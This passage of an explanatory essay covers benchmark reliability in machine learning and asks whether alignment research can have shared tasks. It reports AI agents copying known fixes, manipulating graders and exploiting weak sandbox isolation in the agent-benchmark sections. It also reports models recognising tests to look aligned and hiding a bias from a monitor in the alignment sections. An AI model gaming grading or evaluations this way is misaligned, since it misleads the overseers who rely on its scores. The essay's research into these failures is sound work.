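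A large number of classes can't be the main reason CIFAR-10 and MNIST held up so well, because each has only ten. Similarity between models could help explain both, but Mania and colleagues leave open whether it extends beyond image classification. Recht and colleagues say their experiments offer little evidence for choosing between explanations, and Mania and colleagues expect several to be true at once.

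### Tuning on the test set deliberately

All these studies examined benchmarks after years of use, so nobody knew exactly how researchers had used the test data. In October 2026, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert of Delft University of Technology published a controlled experiment, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They deliberately broke the textbook rule against such tuning and measured the effect. Hyperparameters are settings that a researcher chooses before training, such as how large a step the program takes each time it adjusts its connections.

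They used CIFAR-10, a simplified version of MNIST called MNIST-1D, and three language tasks from GLUE. For each benchmark, they took eight model designs and ran this procedure 30 times on each:

- Divide the data at random into training, validation and test sets.
- Train the design with 30 random choices of hyperparameters.
- Pick the version that did best on the validation set, as the textbooks recommend.
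- Pick the version that did best on the test set, as they forbid.
- Compare the two versions' accuracy on the test set.

This required training 36,000 models. The GLUE tasks were RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). The table shows the range of average gains across the eight designs.

| Benchmark | Test examples, approximately | Gain from tuning on the test set, in points | Runs with no gain | Changes in ranking |
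|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 48.3% | None |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 20.0% | One neighbouring pair swapped |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 12.9% | One neighbouring pair swapped |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 41.2% | None |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 25.8% | None |

The gains are generally larger on smaller test sets, as sampling theory predicts. When there was no gain, it was nearly always because the same version came first on both sets. The two pairs that swapped places had differed by less than the random variation between runs.

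Fregonara and colleagues also scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on the 2,000 new images that Recht's team had collected. The versions tuned on the validation set averaged 86.16% accuracy, and those tuned on the test set averaged 86.12%. The small advantage from tuning on the test set disappeared, as expected if it came from adapting to the original test images.

They report that the gain was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of design and benchmark. But the version that did best on the test set can never score below the other one there, so the gain cannot be negative, which makes significance easy to reach. The size of the gain is more informative, and it was usually smaller than the variation between runs.

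A small gain from tuning on the test set can still change which of two close models ranks higher if only one team does it, because averaging over many runs removes random variation but not a consistent advantage. On CIFAR-10, VGG averaged 93.58% when tuned on the validation set and 93.71% when tuned on the test set. ResNet-44, tuned on the validation set, averaged 93.61%. A team that tuned VGG on the test set would therefore appear to beat a team that had tuned ResNet-44 correctly, although ResNet-44 did slightly better when both were tuned on the validation set.

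Fregonara and colleagues recognise this problem and claim only that rankings hold when everyone tunes in the same way. They encourage researchers to say when they have tuned on the test set, which would at least let readers see when a comparison is unequal. But readers still couldn't tell how much a team gained from the tuning, because that depends on how many versions the team tried and how large the test set was.

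The experiment used only 30 random settings, and none of them depended on earlier scores. A team or an automated program that uses each result to choose its next version could overfit much more. Fregonara and colleagues repeated one MNIST-1D experiment with 100 settings and found much the same result, but they also enlarged the test set from about 736 examples to 10,000. The repeat therefore can't show what a longer search would do to a small test set.

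They also measured one search at a time, whereas over the life of a benchmark many groups make such choices, publish the ones that worked and build on each other's results. The studies of MNIST, Kaggle and SQuAD suggest that the accumulated damage was small on those tests, but they cover only the researchers and methods of their time.

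## What changed with language models and agents

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 remained useful through years of reuse, but under conditions that no longer hold. Researchers trained their models on the same public images, so they knew roughly what was in the training data. A classifier could only name a class during the test. Developers now train language models on a large part of the public internet and seldom say which part. Agents can also run programs, read files and sometimes browse the web during a test.

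### Contamination

If someone posts a test's questions and answers online, any model later trained on that page may learn them, even if its developer never looks at a leaderboard. This contamination can expose a model to the answers in one step, whereas adaptive overfitting builds up score by score. The guarantees behind the Ladder and the reusable holdout don't cover contamination, because they apply only to what competitors learn from scores.

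Researchers can measure the effect by writing new questions to match the old ones, as Recht's team did for images. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and tests for AI, wrote GSM1k, a set of about a thousand problems in the style of the school arithmetic test GSM8K. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems than on the old ones, while the leading models did about as well on both. Unequal losses like these can change a ranking, unlike the fairly even losses on the rebuilt ImageNet test.

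Programming benchmarks are especially likely to overlap with models' training data, since their makers usually take the tasks from public code. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study of two collections of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Models did better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with a gap of 32% to 62.5%. Part of that gap could arise because problems that appear often online are also easier.

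OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports more direct evidence from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Each task gives a model a bug report from an open-source project on GitHub, and hidden tests check the model's fix. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task for 15 turns, with GPT-5 changing its approach to draw out memorized details. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original human fix or exact details of the task. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

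GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the bug report never mentioned, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. This is good evidence that models had seen some of the answers. We can't tell from it how much that raised their scores, because a model may remember a fix that it could have written anyway.

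A tester can measure how much a model gains from looking up answers by running it with and without access to them, though answers it learned in training can't easily be removed. Jain ran this comparison at Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool and its own coding model, and reported it in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An AI auditor first read the records of Claude Opus 4.8 Max attempting all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. It judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from finding the known fix, usually on the public web and sometimes in a record of the project's later changes that was still among the task's files.

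When Jain removed that record and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Jain also reran SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar test that covers several programming languages. These are four of the 18 combinations of model and effort setting he listed:

| System | Standard score | Score with answers blocked | Standard rank | Rank with answers blocked |
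|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 11 | 13 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15 | 8 |

Cursor competes with some of the companies whose models it tested, but its own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, which makes the finding easier to believe. The exact gaps are less certain. Jain notes that they depend on the prompt, and that models tried to find the answer more often when it told them to work without stopping.

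*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that a frontier model copied fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of them, a loss of 114 tasks or about 16 points. The paper also describes a separate repair of the benchmark, in which blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes. By McNemar's test, a split this uneven would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

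Models often copied fixes for tasks they could probably have solved without them. By Jain's figures, Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix on about 400 tasks but solved only about 100 fewer without access, so it could probably have solved about three-quarters of the 400 unaided. In the GitHub comparison, the share was about two-thirds. Counting every copied answer as inflation therefore overstates how much copying raised scores, but the increase was still 14 to 16 points, which is more than most of the leads people argue about.

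Hiding where a task came from does not reliably stop agents from copying the answer. *DoGBench* (2026) asks agents to write user documentation for software changes. In an earlier version that allowed internet access, agents retrieved the original change from GitHub in 31% of runs, even though the benchmark masked its identity. In another 6%, agents copied from earlier agents' work because they shared a computer.

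A working programmer would also search for an existing fix, so a test without the internet is less realistic. Jain accepts this and doesn't want every test to block internet access, but he objects to calling the result coding ability when it also measures access to known answers. Blocking the internet solves that problem, but Dan and colleagues concede that it doesn't rule out memorisation, because the public fixes are older than the models.

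Evaluators can avoid memorisation by scoring models only on problems that appeared after their training ended. LiveCodeBench supports this by collecting programming problems with their dates. However, this method requires a constant supply of new problems, and if two models are tested on problems from different months, their scores can't be compared problem by problem.

Moritz Hardt, with Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner, proposed another remedy in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). They are concerned about practice as much as leaked answers. A developer can legitimately train a model on thousands of problems of the kind a test uses, and that model will outscore an equally capable one that had no practice. They suggest fine-tuning every model (training it a little further) on the same task data before comparing them. When they did this on a knowledge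 test and GSM8K, the apparent advantage of newer models over older ones largely disappeared.

Fine-tuning every model on the same examples before testing restores something close to the ImageNet arrangement, in which everyone shared a training set. It works only for models that outsiders can fine-tune, and it is more useful to researchers than to customers, who will use the model as sold. It also doesn't remove test answers that a model has already memorised.

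### Selective submission

Chatbot Arena avoids leaked answers by having no fixed questions. Visitors type whatever they like, two anonymous models reply, and the visitors vote for the better reply. The votes produce a public ranking that AI companies quote when they launch a model.

Shivalika Singh and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the leaderboard's operators let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would on average have been about two standard errors too high, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of twenty equal models.

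The private tests also produce data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received about 30%. In one of their experiments, adding arena data to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on arena-style questions. That gain might not carry over to anything else.

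The operators replied that the paper contained errors. They said that any company could submit more models for testing, and that one company's choice to test more often did not make the ranking unfair to another. They also said it made no sense to publish scores for models that the public couldn't use.

The reply is partly fair. The 27 variants were probably not equally good, and choosing the one people like best is a normal part of product development. New votes after release would also correct for luck, as Netflix's second set of ratings did. But neither argument addresses the complaint about data, and readers of the ranking could not tell how many variants had been tried for each entry. Singh and colleagues recommended a ban on withdrawing scores and a published limit on private variants.

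A company can also choose which test to report. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, compared with 68.5% for its previous model. OpenAI gave no scores for other companies' models and did not describe the tasks, so nobody outside could check the result or compare it with other companies' models, as the common task framework allows.

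### Faulty tests

A person can check an image label by looking at one picture, but a coding task has a written description, a software environment and hidden tests, any of which can contain errors. Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. Few people can judge that without solving the task themselves.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the benchmark as a human-validated subset of an earlier collection, SWE-bench. Three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found that 59.4% had serious faults, in three groups:

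- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insisted on an unstated detail of how the original programmer had written the fix. One imported a function by name, so any solution that gave the function another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

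That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full 500. If nobody could pass them honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. A model could pass some of the faulty tasks by remembering the original fix, and OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. So near the top of the leaderboard, a higher score was as much a sign of contamination as of skill.

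OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had introduced the new benchmark as resistant to contamination and made of code that models had not seen. Within eight months, the best pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, then reported similar faults there. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In a parallel review, five engineers looked at each flagged task and counted 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and retracted its recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial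 Analysis had already dropped the test after finding models that copied solutions from the project's history.

Tasks taken from GitHub are bound to be untidy, because programmers wrote them for each other and not as exam questions. Carefully written problems can contain errors too. FrontierMath consists of unpublished problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) put the figure at 42% and announced a corrected set. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

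| Benchmark | Released or completed | Flaws published | Lag | Share of faulty items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 August 2024 | 23 February 2026 | 18 months | At least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks, or about 16% of all 500 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | 19 September 2025 | 8 July 2026 | Almost 10 months | About 30% of 731 |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 28 February 2025 | 11 May 2026 | 14 months | About 43% of 300 |
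| FrontierMath, Tier 4 (the hardest) | 30 June 2025 | 11 May 2026 | 10 months | 38% of 50 |

The shares are not strictly comparable. OpenAI examined only the tasks that its model often failed or its filter flagged, so it could have missed faults in the others. Dan and colleagues, many of whom work at Scale AI, reviewed SWE-Bench Pro again and repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks (66%). That figure is not directly comparable with the 30% either, because for 223 of the 480 tasks they changed only files used in grading, often to run fewer unrelated tests.

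The faults had hidden some of what the systems could do. Of 27 instructions they rewrote, 18 belonged to tasks that no system had passed in the old version, and all the frontier systems could now solve 15 of those. To check each rewritten instruction, they had a second engineer write a solution from the text alone, and kept the change only if the solution passed the hidden tests. On the corrected set of 642 tasks, Claude Opus 5 reached 99.4%.

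Most of these faults made models look worse than they were, while contamination made them look better. The two errors partly cancel in a published score, so a plausible score doesn't show that either is small. The ranking of models may still hold. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that correcting the problems raised scores but left the order of models broadly intact. That would fit the ImageNet pattern, though the source is a company blog post, which is weak evidence.

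### Models as auditors

The people who write a task have trouble finding its faults because they know what they meant and don't notice what they left out. Several groups have therefore used language models to look for faults, since a model can read a task's instructions, tests and reference solution side by side.

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, built such an auditor and tested it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped check. It found 12 faults that the benchmark's creators then confirmed. One instruction asked for a list of drugs as chemical formulas in a standard notation, but the grading program looked for the drugs' names. On 50 tasks from a second benchmark, five models working together found 83.3% of the problems that human experts had found independently, and the audit cost less than $15.

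In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) did the same on a much larger scale, with 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Their auditor found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The share was lowest in mathematics (13.2%), followed by coding (14.1%), and highest in safety and alignment (42.2%). Safety and alignment tests often rely on another language model or a written list of criteria for grading, and about half of their faults were in the grading.

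These percentages are estimates, because the auditor misses some problems and raises some false alarms. In a check by Wang and colleagues, it found 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of agents working at a command line, had independently repaired. When the researchers inspected 11 further findings by hand, they fully agreed with eight.

Removing the tasks flagged as broken raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by nearly 10% each and changed the rankings. The rise alone is weak evidence that those tasks were broken, because averages would also rise if the auditor had mistaken hard tasks for broken ones.

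For this reason the repaired SWE-Bench Pro still needed human reviewers. Dan and colleagues used two kinds of AI audit, one of the task files alone and one of strong models' failed attempts. The audits flagged 200 tasks in the final round, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags. The engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks, most often flags claiming that an instruction gave away the solution. The audit of failed attempts found 39 faulty tasks that the other had missed.

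Some benchmark faults appear only when a model is good enough to reach them. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents must reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The benchmark has only 45 tasks, but the logs of strong agents revealed 15 errors and 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as an answer already in the files, that weaker agents had not got far enough to encounter.

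### Agents that score without solving

The program that grades an agent may run on the same computer the agent uses during the test. If the two are not properly separated, the agent may be able to affect its grade without doing the task. ImageNet did not have this problem, because a classifier could not access the scoring program.

In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that eight of the most widely used agent benchmarks had this weakness. According to Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, the researchers called it a systemic failure of isolation. They built an agent that exploited it to get full or nearly full marks on seven of the benchmarks and 73% on the other, without solving any tasks.

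The Berkeley agent was built to cheat, so its scores measure how weak the tests were, not how often ordinary agents exploit such weaknesses. On that question, Buntz reports a 2025 finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that models such as o3 manipulated their grading in up to 100% of attempts at certain tasks where they could see the scoring program.

Such behaviour was rare on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, where the testers looked for it and tried to prevent it. Dan and colleagues found that some agents that could not download software they needed made a fake version outside the fix they were submitting. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this on three of 642 tasks. These submissions passed when the grader ran in the agent's own workspace but failed when the team graded only the submitted fix in a clean copy of the environment, which is now their standard procedure. This procedure can't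 catch a fake inside the submitted fix, so the team also inspects the fixes.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a method for repairing graders automatically. One AI system looks for ways to pass a task without doing it, and another repairs the grader. The researchers used a weaker model for this, then tested the repaired graders against stronger models on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. Among models that knew how the grader worked, the rate of successful cheating fell by 33 to 43 percentage points, while honest success rates changed by at most about two points. But Claude Opus 5 still succeeded in 63.1% of its attempts to cheat, so the repaired graders were still unsafe to rely on.

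### One model, several scores

A language model has no single score, even on a sound test that nobody cheats on, because the result also depends on its harness. On one day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare Astra with other companies' models. Someone who wants to know what Astra can do with a good harness would reasonably prefer the higher one.

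Harnesses can also reverse a ranking. On their corrected version of CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 solved every task with a harness called CORE-Agent, while GPT-5.4 solved 51.3%. With OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% at the same effort setting, while Opus 4.6 solved 92.3% with Anthropic's. The benchmark has only 39 tasks, so the last two scores are too close to separate the models, but sampling error can't explain GPT-5.4's gain of about 44 points.

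The effect is sometimes smaller. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch AI analysis in which changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Dan and colleagues tested three models on their corrected tasks, running each model in three harnesses. Scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The harness often affected cost more than scores. Kimi K3 used about twice as much text per solved task in one harness as in another.

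The same open model can also score differently depending on which company hosts it. The Decoder reports that GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on a test of science questions through some hosts and less than 40% through others. The causes included cut-off replies and settings that the host had not passed on correctly. A leaderboard would list such a low score under the model's name, even though the host caused it.

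Rankings also shift because benchmarks combine many tasks into one score, as SuperGLUE did. On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 94.9% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 93.2%. Of the 51 tasks that Dan and colleagues set aside as the hardest, Gemini solved 58.8% and Sonnet solved 88.2%. Gemini ranks higher overall because it solved about 98% of the other 591 tasks, while Sonnet solved about 94%.

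The hard tasks are 8% of the set. If they were more than about 13%, Sonnet would come first without any change to either model. The comparison is a little unfair to any models whose failures were used to select the hard tasks, and the two models used different harnesses, but the same arithmetic would apply to any two models with different strengths.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt found a general trade-off between the two. The more the rankings of models differ from task to task, the more a benchmark's overall ranking shifts when someone makes a trivial change to the benchmark. ImageNet's ranking was stable partly because it had one task. A benchmark broad enough to represent everything people do with a language model will tend to have an unstable winner. Allouah and Duchi showed that a developer who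 can see several separate scores also has more to overfit to.

### How quickly the errors came out

Researchers found and published these flaws, and in several cases repaired the test. CIFAR-10 was nine years old before anyone rebuilt its test set, so a lag of 10 to 18 months is an improvement. Some delay is unavoidable if faults appear only when agents are strong enough to reach them.

But benchmarks also lose their usefulness faster now. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's audit came almost ten months after the release. By then most of the progress the benchmark would ever measure had already happened, and companies had used its scores to sell models. Ganhotra describes an imaginary engineering director who reorganises a team because of a score in a sales presentation, and a later correction to the benchmark would not undo that reorganisation.

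When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it told other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew that advice less than five months later. Before recommending SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had checked it for contamination and found less than in SWE-bench Verified. The audit that found the broken tasks came after the recommendation.

Nadgir and colleagues think it is a mistake to replace a benchmark whenever scores reach the ceiling, because the new test brings new faults and the old one, once repaired, can still show which agents are cheaper or more reliable. Dan and colleagues agree, and suggest numbering the versions of a benchmark so that people know which one a score refers to.

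Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail that lists what the auditors checked, what they removed and which requirements the tests left unstated. He complains that OpenAI published its conclusions about both benchmarks without its verdict on each task. An outsider who doubts OpenAI's 30% figure therefore has to repeat the audit.

People can also keep using an old version of a test after a repair is published. Agents could find the answers to SWE-bench tasks in the record of later changes. The maintainers removed that record, but Jain found that Cursor was still running copies of the test from before the repair.

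## Whether alignment research can have such tasks: the positions

When auditors found a faulty coding or mathematics problem, they could usually work out the right answer. Alignment researchers often can't do this, so their disputes can last for years. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) quotes a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be disastrous. Yudkowsky complained that people had argued for ten years over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, and still couldn't tell who was right. A common task might shorten such disputes, if anyone can build one.

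### What a task needs to settle a dispute

A shared task has to meet four conditions:

- The referee knows the answer and the competitors do not.
- Scoring is cheap and impartial.
- People on both sides agree that the score stands for the question they are arguing about.
- Competitors can't easily raise the score without getting better at what it stands for.

CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, met all four conditions. Each round had new, unpublished answers, a computer could score the predictions, and biologists cared about exactly what it scored. A typical alignment question is whether a model has a hidden goal, one it pursues while concealing it from its developers and users.

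For an ordinary model, no referee knows the correct answer. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, because behaviour alone doesn't show which label is correct. For example, a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One experiment rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities and used a monitor to penalise any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned to hide its bias or only picked up a habit of harsher wording.

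Researchers often induce deception by putting a model in a fictional scenario, where it may only be playing a part. Smith and colleagues also found prompts that seemed to change what a model believed, so an apparent lie might be honest.

Organisers can create a task with a known answer by training a goal into a model and asking competitors to find it. Scoring is then easy, because a judge who knows the goal only has to check whether a competitor's description matches it. But the training may not produce the goal listed in the answer key. Smith and colleagues point out that a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably following a trained response, not trying to make Alice believe anything.

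Without a planted goal, a judge has to weigh transcripts, internal measurements and experiments. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks without clear evaluation criteria "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. But when human judgement is systematically wrong, asking more judges produces the same error.

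It is also hard to agree on what the score stands for. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, describe two medical services that use the same model. One relays the model's first answer about a drug interaction. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before recommending anything. They write a system's behaviour in use as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *M* is the model, *S* the software around it and *C* the users and setting. A test of *M* alone can't determine *B* unless *S* and *C* are fixed or don't matter. Anyone who doubts a test that found no hidden goal can therefore say that it left out the circumstances in which the goal would appear.

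Alignment tests are harder to protect from optimisation than ImageNet was, because the model can also act in ways that raise its score. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The intervention could have caused some of the misbehaviour, though the DeepMind team doubts that it did.

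### The case for building shared tasks

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, and reports that the field still lacks widely accepted benchmarks. Different groups optimise their methods for different things, so their claims of progress are often hard to compare directly. Jelinek had the same complaint about speech recognition in the 1970s.

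*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) proposes benchmarks like those in the rest of machine learning, the remedy that worked for speech recognition. It suggests that models whose inner workings are already known could supply the correct answers. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, has already cast doubt on one use of sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's internal activity into simpler parts that people can try to label.

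The DeepMind team argues from its own experience with the same technique. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how accurately a small number of parts could reconstruct the original activity. Those scores improved, but nobody knew what an improvement meant. The team learned more when it made predictions that could fail. It expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly did not. The team then gave the research a lower priority, and doubts it could have made that decision with any confidence without testing such predictions.

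It now recommends tying each project to a proxy task, an objective task that gives feedback from experiments and tracks progress towards the real goal. To choose one, researchers should ask whether success would make them believe they were closer to the goal. A proxy task that a team sets for itself can correct that team's mistakes, but its rivals don't have to accept the result, as they would if the task were shared and a neutral referee scored it.

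The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, has applied this position to model behaviour. Its researchers helped build HarmBench, which tests whether models carry out harmful requests, and MASK, which tests whether they lie under pressure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) note that public benchmarks already measure deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). They think it is comparatively safe to let AI agents work on such problems, because benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a fix works, rather than a person the agent might persuade.

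Supporters also accept that the existing tasks are too easy. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a proposal for a shared competition, argues that current interpretability benchmarks use rudimentary or artificial settings, which limits what researchers can learn about the most advanced models. The competition would instead test whether models that solve hard reasoning problems do so robustly.

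### The case that the main questions have no answer key

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a score has improved. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue, and they never see the answer, or don't see it by the time they need it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't in this last group because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

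Much alignment research is normal science, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating it. But he counts several of the field's central tasks as conceptual, including working out how advanced AI might go wrong, criticising safety methods that nobody can yet test, and making a safety case (an argument that a system is safe to use). People have a weak record of agreeing on conceptual questions, as philosophy and politics show.

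Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, add that developers can't safely run the most important experiment, which is to put a very capable system where it could do serious harm and see whether it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models with planted flaws, and then judge how much the results show about the real system. There is no answer key to check that judgement against. In most sciences, later work corrects bad judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves, until experiments and relativity led them to abandon it. In alignment, the correction might come only after someone had deployed a dangerous system.

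Carlsmith discusses several arguments of this kind and finds none of them decisive. He agrees that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligent AI would take over the world if it could, but points out that people often make reliable predictions about situations they haven't observed. For example, he is confident that Bob won't stab him with a butcher's knife, although he has never handed Bob one. This comparison makes his case look slightly stronger than it is, because we know a great deal about how people behave with knives and nothing about how AI systems behave when they could take over.

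His better reply is that questions can become testable over time. Ideas about models that only pretend to be aligned were once purely theoretical, and researchers can now test some of them. He also suggests ways to create answer keys for conceptual work, such as planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and seeing whether AI assistance helps people find mistakes they had missed.

### The case that shared tasks do harm

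Wei Dai, a computer scientist, argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that company leaders and policymakers will probably hold back an AI system while they can see an unsolved safety problem. He calls such problems legible. Solving them removes the reason to wait, even if problems that leaders don't notice or understand remain. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has "low or even negative expected value" for preventing a catastrophe.

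Dai's argument is about problems in general, but it applies to benchmarks because leaderboard scores are especially legible. However, a new benchmark can also make a neglected problem visible and so give leaders a reason to wait. By Dai's reasoning, then, the harm comes mainly from raising scores on problems that everyone already recognises.

False assurance can also come from combining tests. Suppose a dangerous model has a one-in-ten chance of passing each of five safety tests. If the tests fail independently, it will pass all five about once in 100,000 tries. But if it passes only when it recognises that it is being tested, and it recognises either all five tests or none, it will pass all five once in ten tries. A safety assessment that assumed independence would then be wrong by a factor of 10,000. Bowkis and colleagues warn that this kind of error could be catastrophic even if every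 individual result is correct.

Smith and colleagues note that xAI already uses MASK scores in its risk management framework, but they find it unclear whether some of MASK's scenarios lead a model to deceive or only to play a role.

Another worry is that scores will draw effort away from understanding. In a comment on the DeepMind team's essay, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their discoveries would be useful. He thinks deep learning grew partly because AI researchers stopped trying to understand cognition and pursued more legible metrics instead, though he admits that such a story is easy to fit to the past. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) makes a similar prediction for interpretability, that when a field pursues both understanding and a metric, work on the metric displaces work on understanding.

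The DeepMind team accepts part of this. It says some researchers should do undirected work and warns that a proxy task is "not some benchmark to blindly optimise". For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would score very well on a poor test but miss real deception. But the team thinks researchers already favour work that satisfies their curiosity, so it wants more of them to move towards measurable tasks.

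### Where they really disagree

Few of these people hold a pure position. Carlsmith wants a lot of experimental work, and the DeepMind team worries about Goodhart's law. Their remaining disagreements depend largely on two factual questions.

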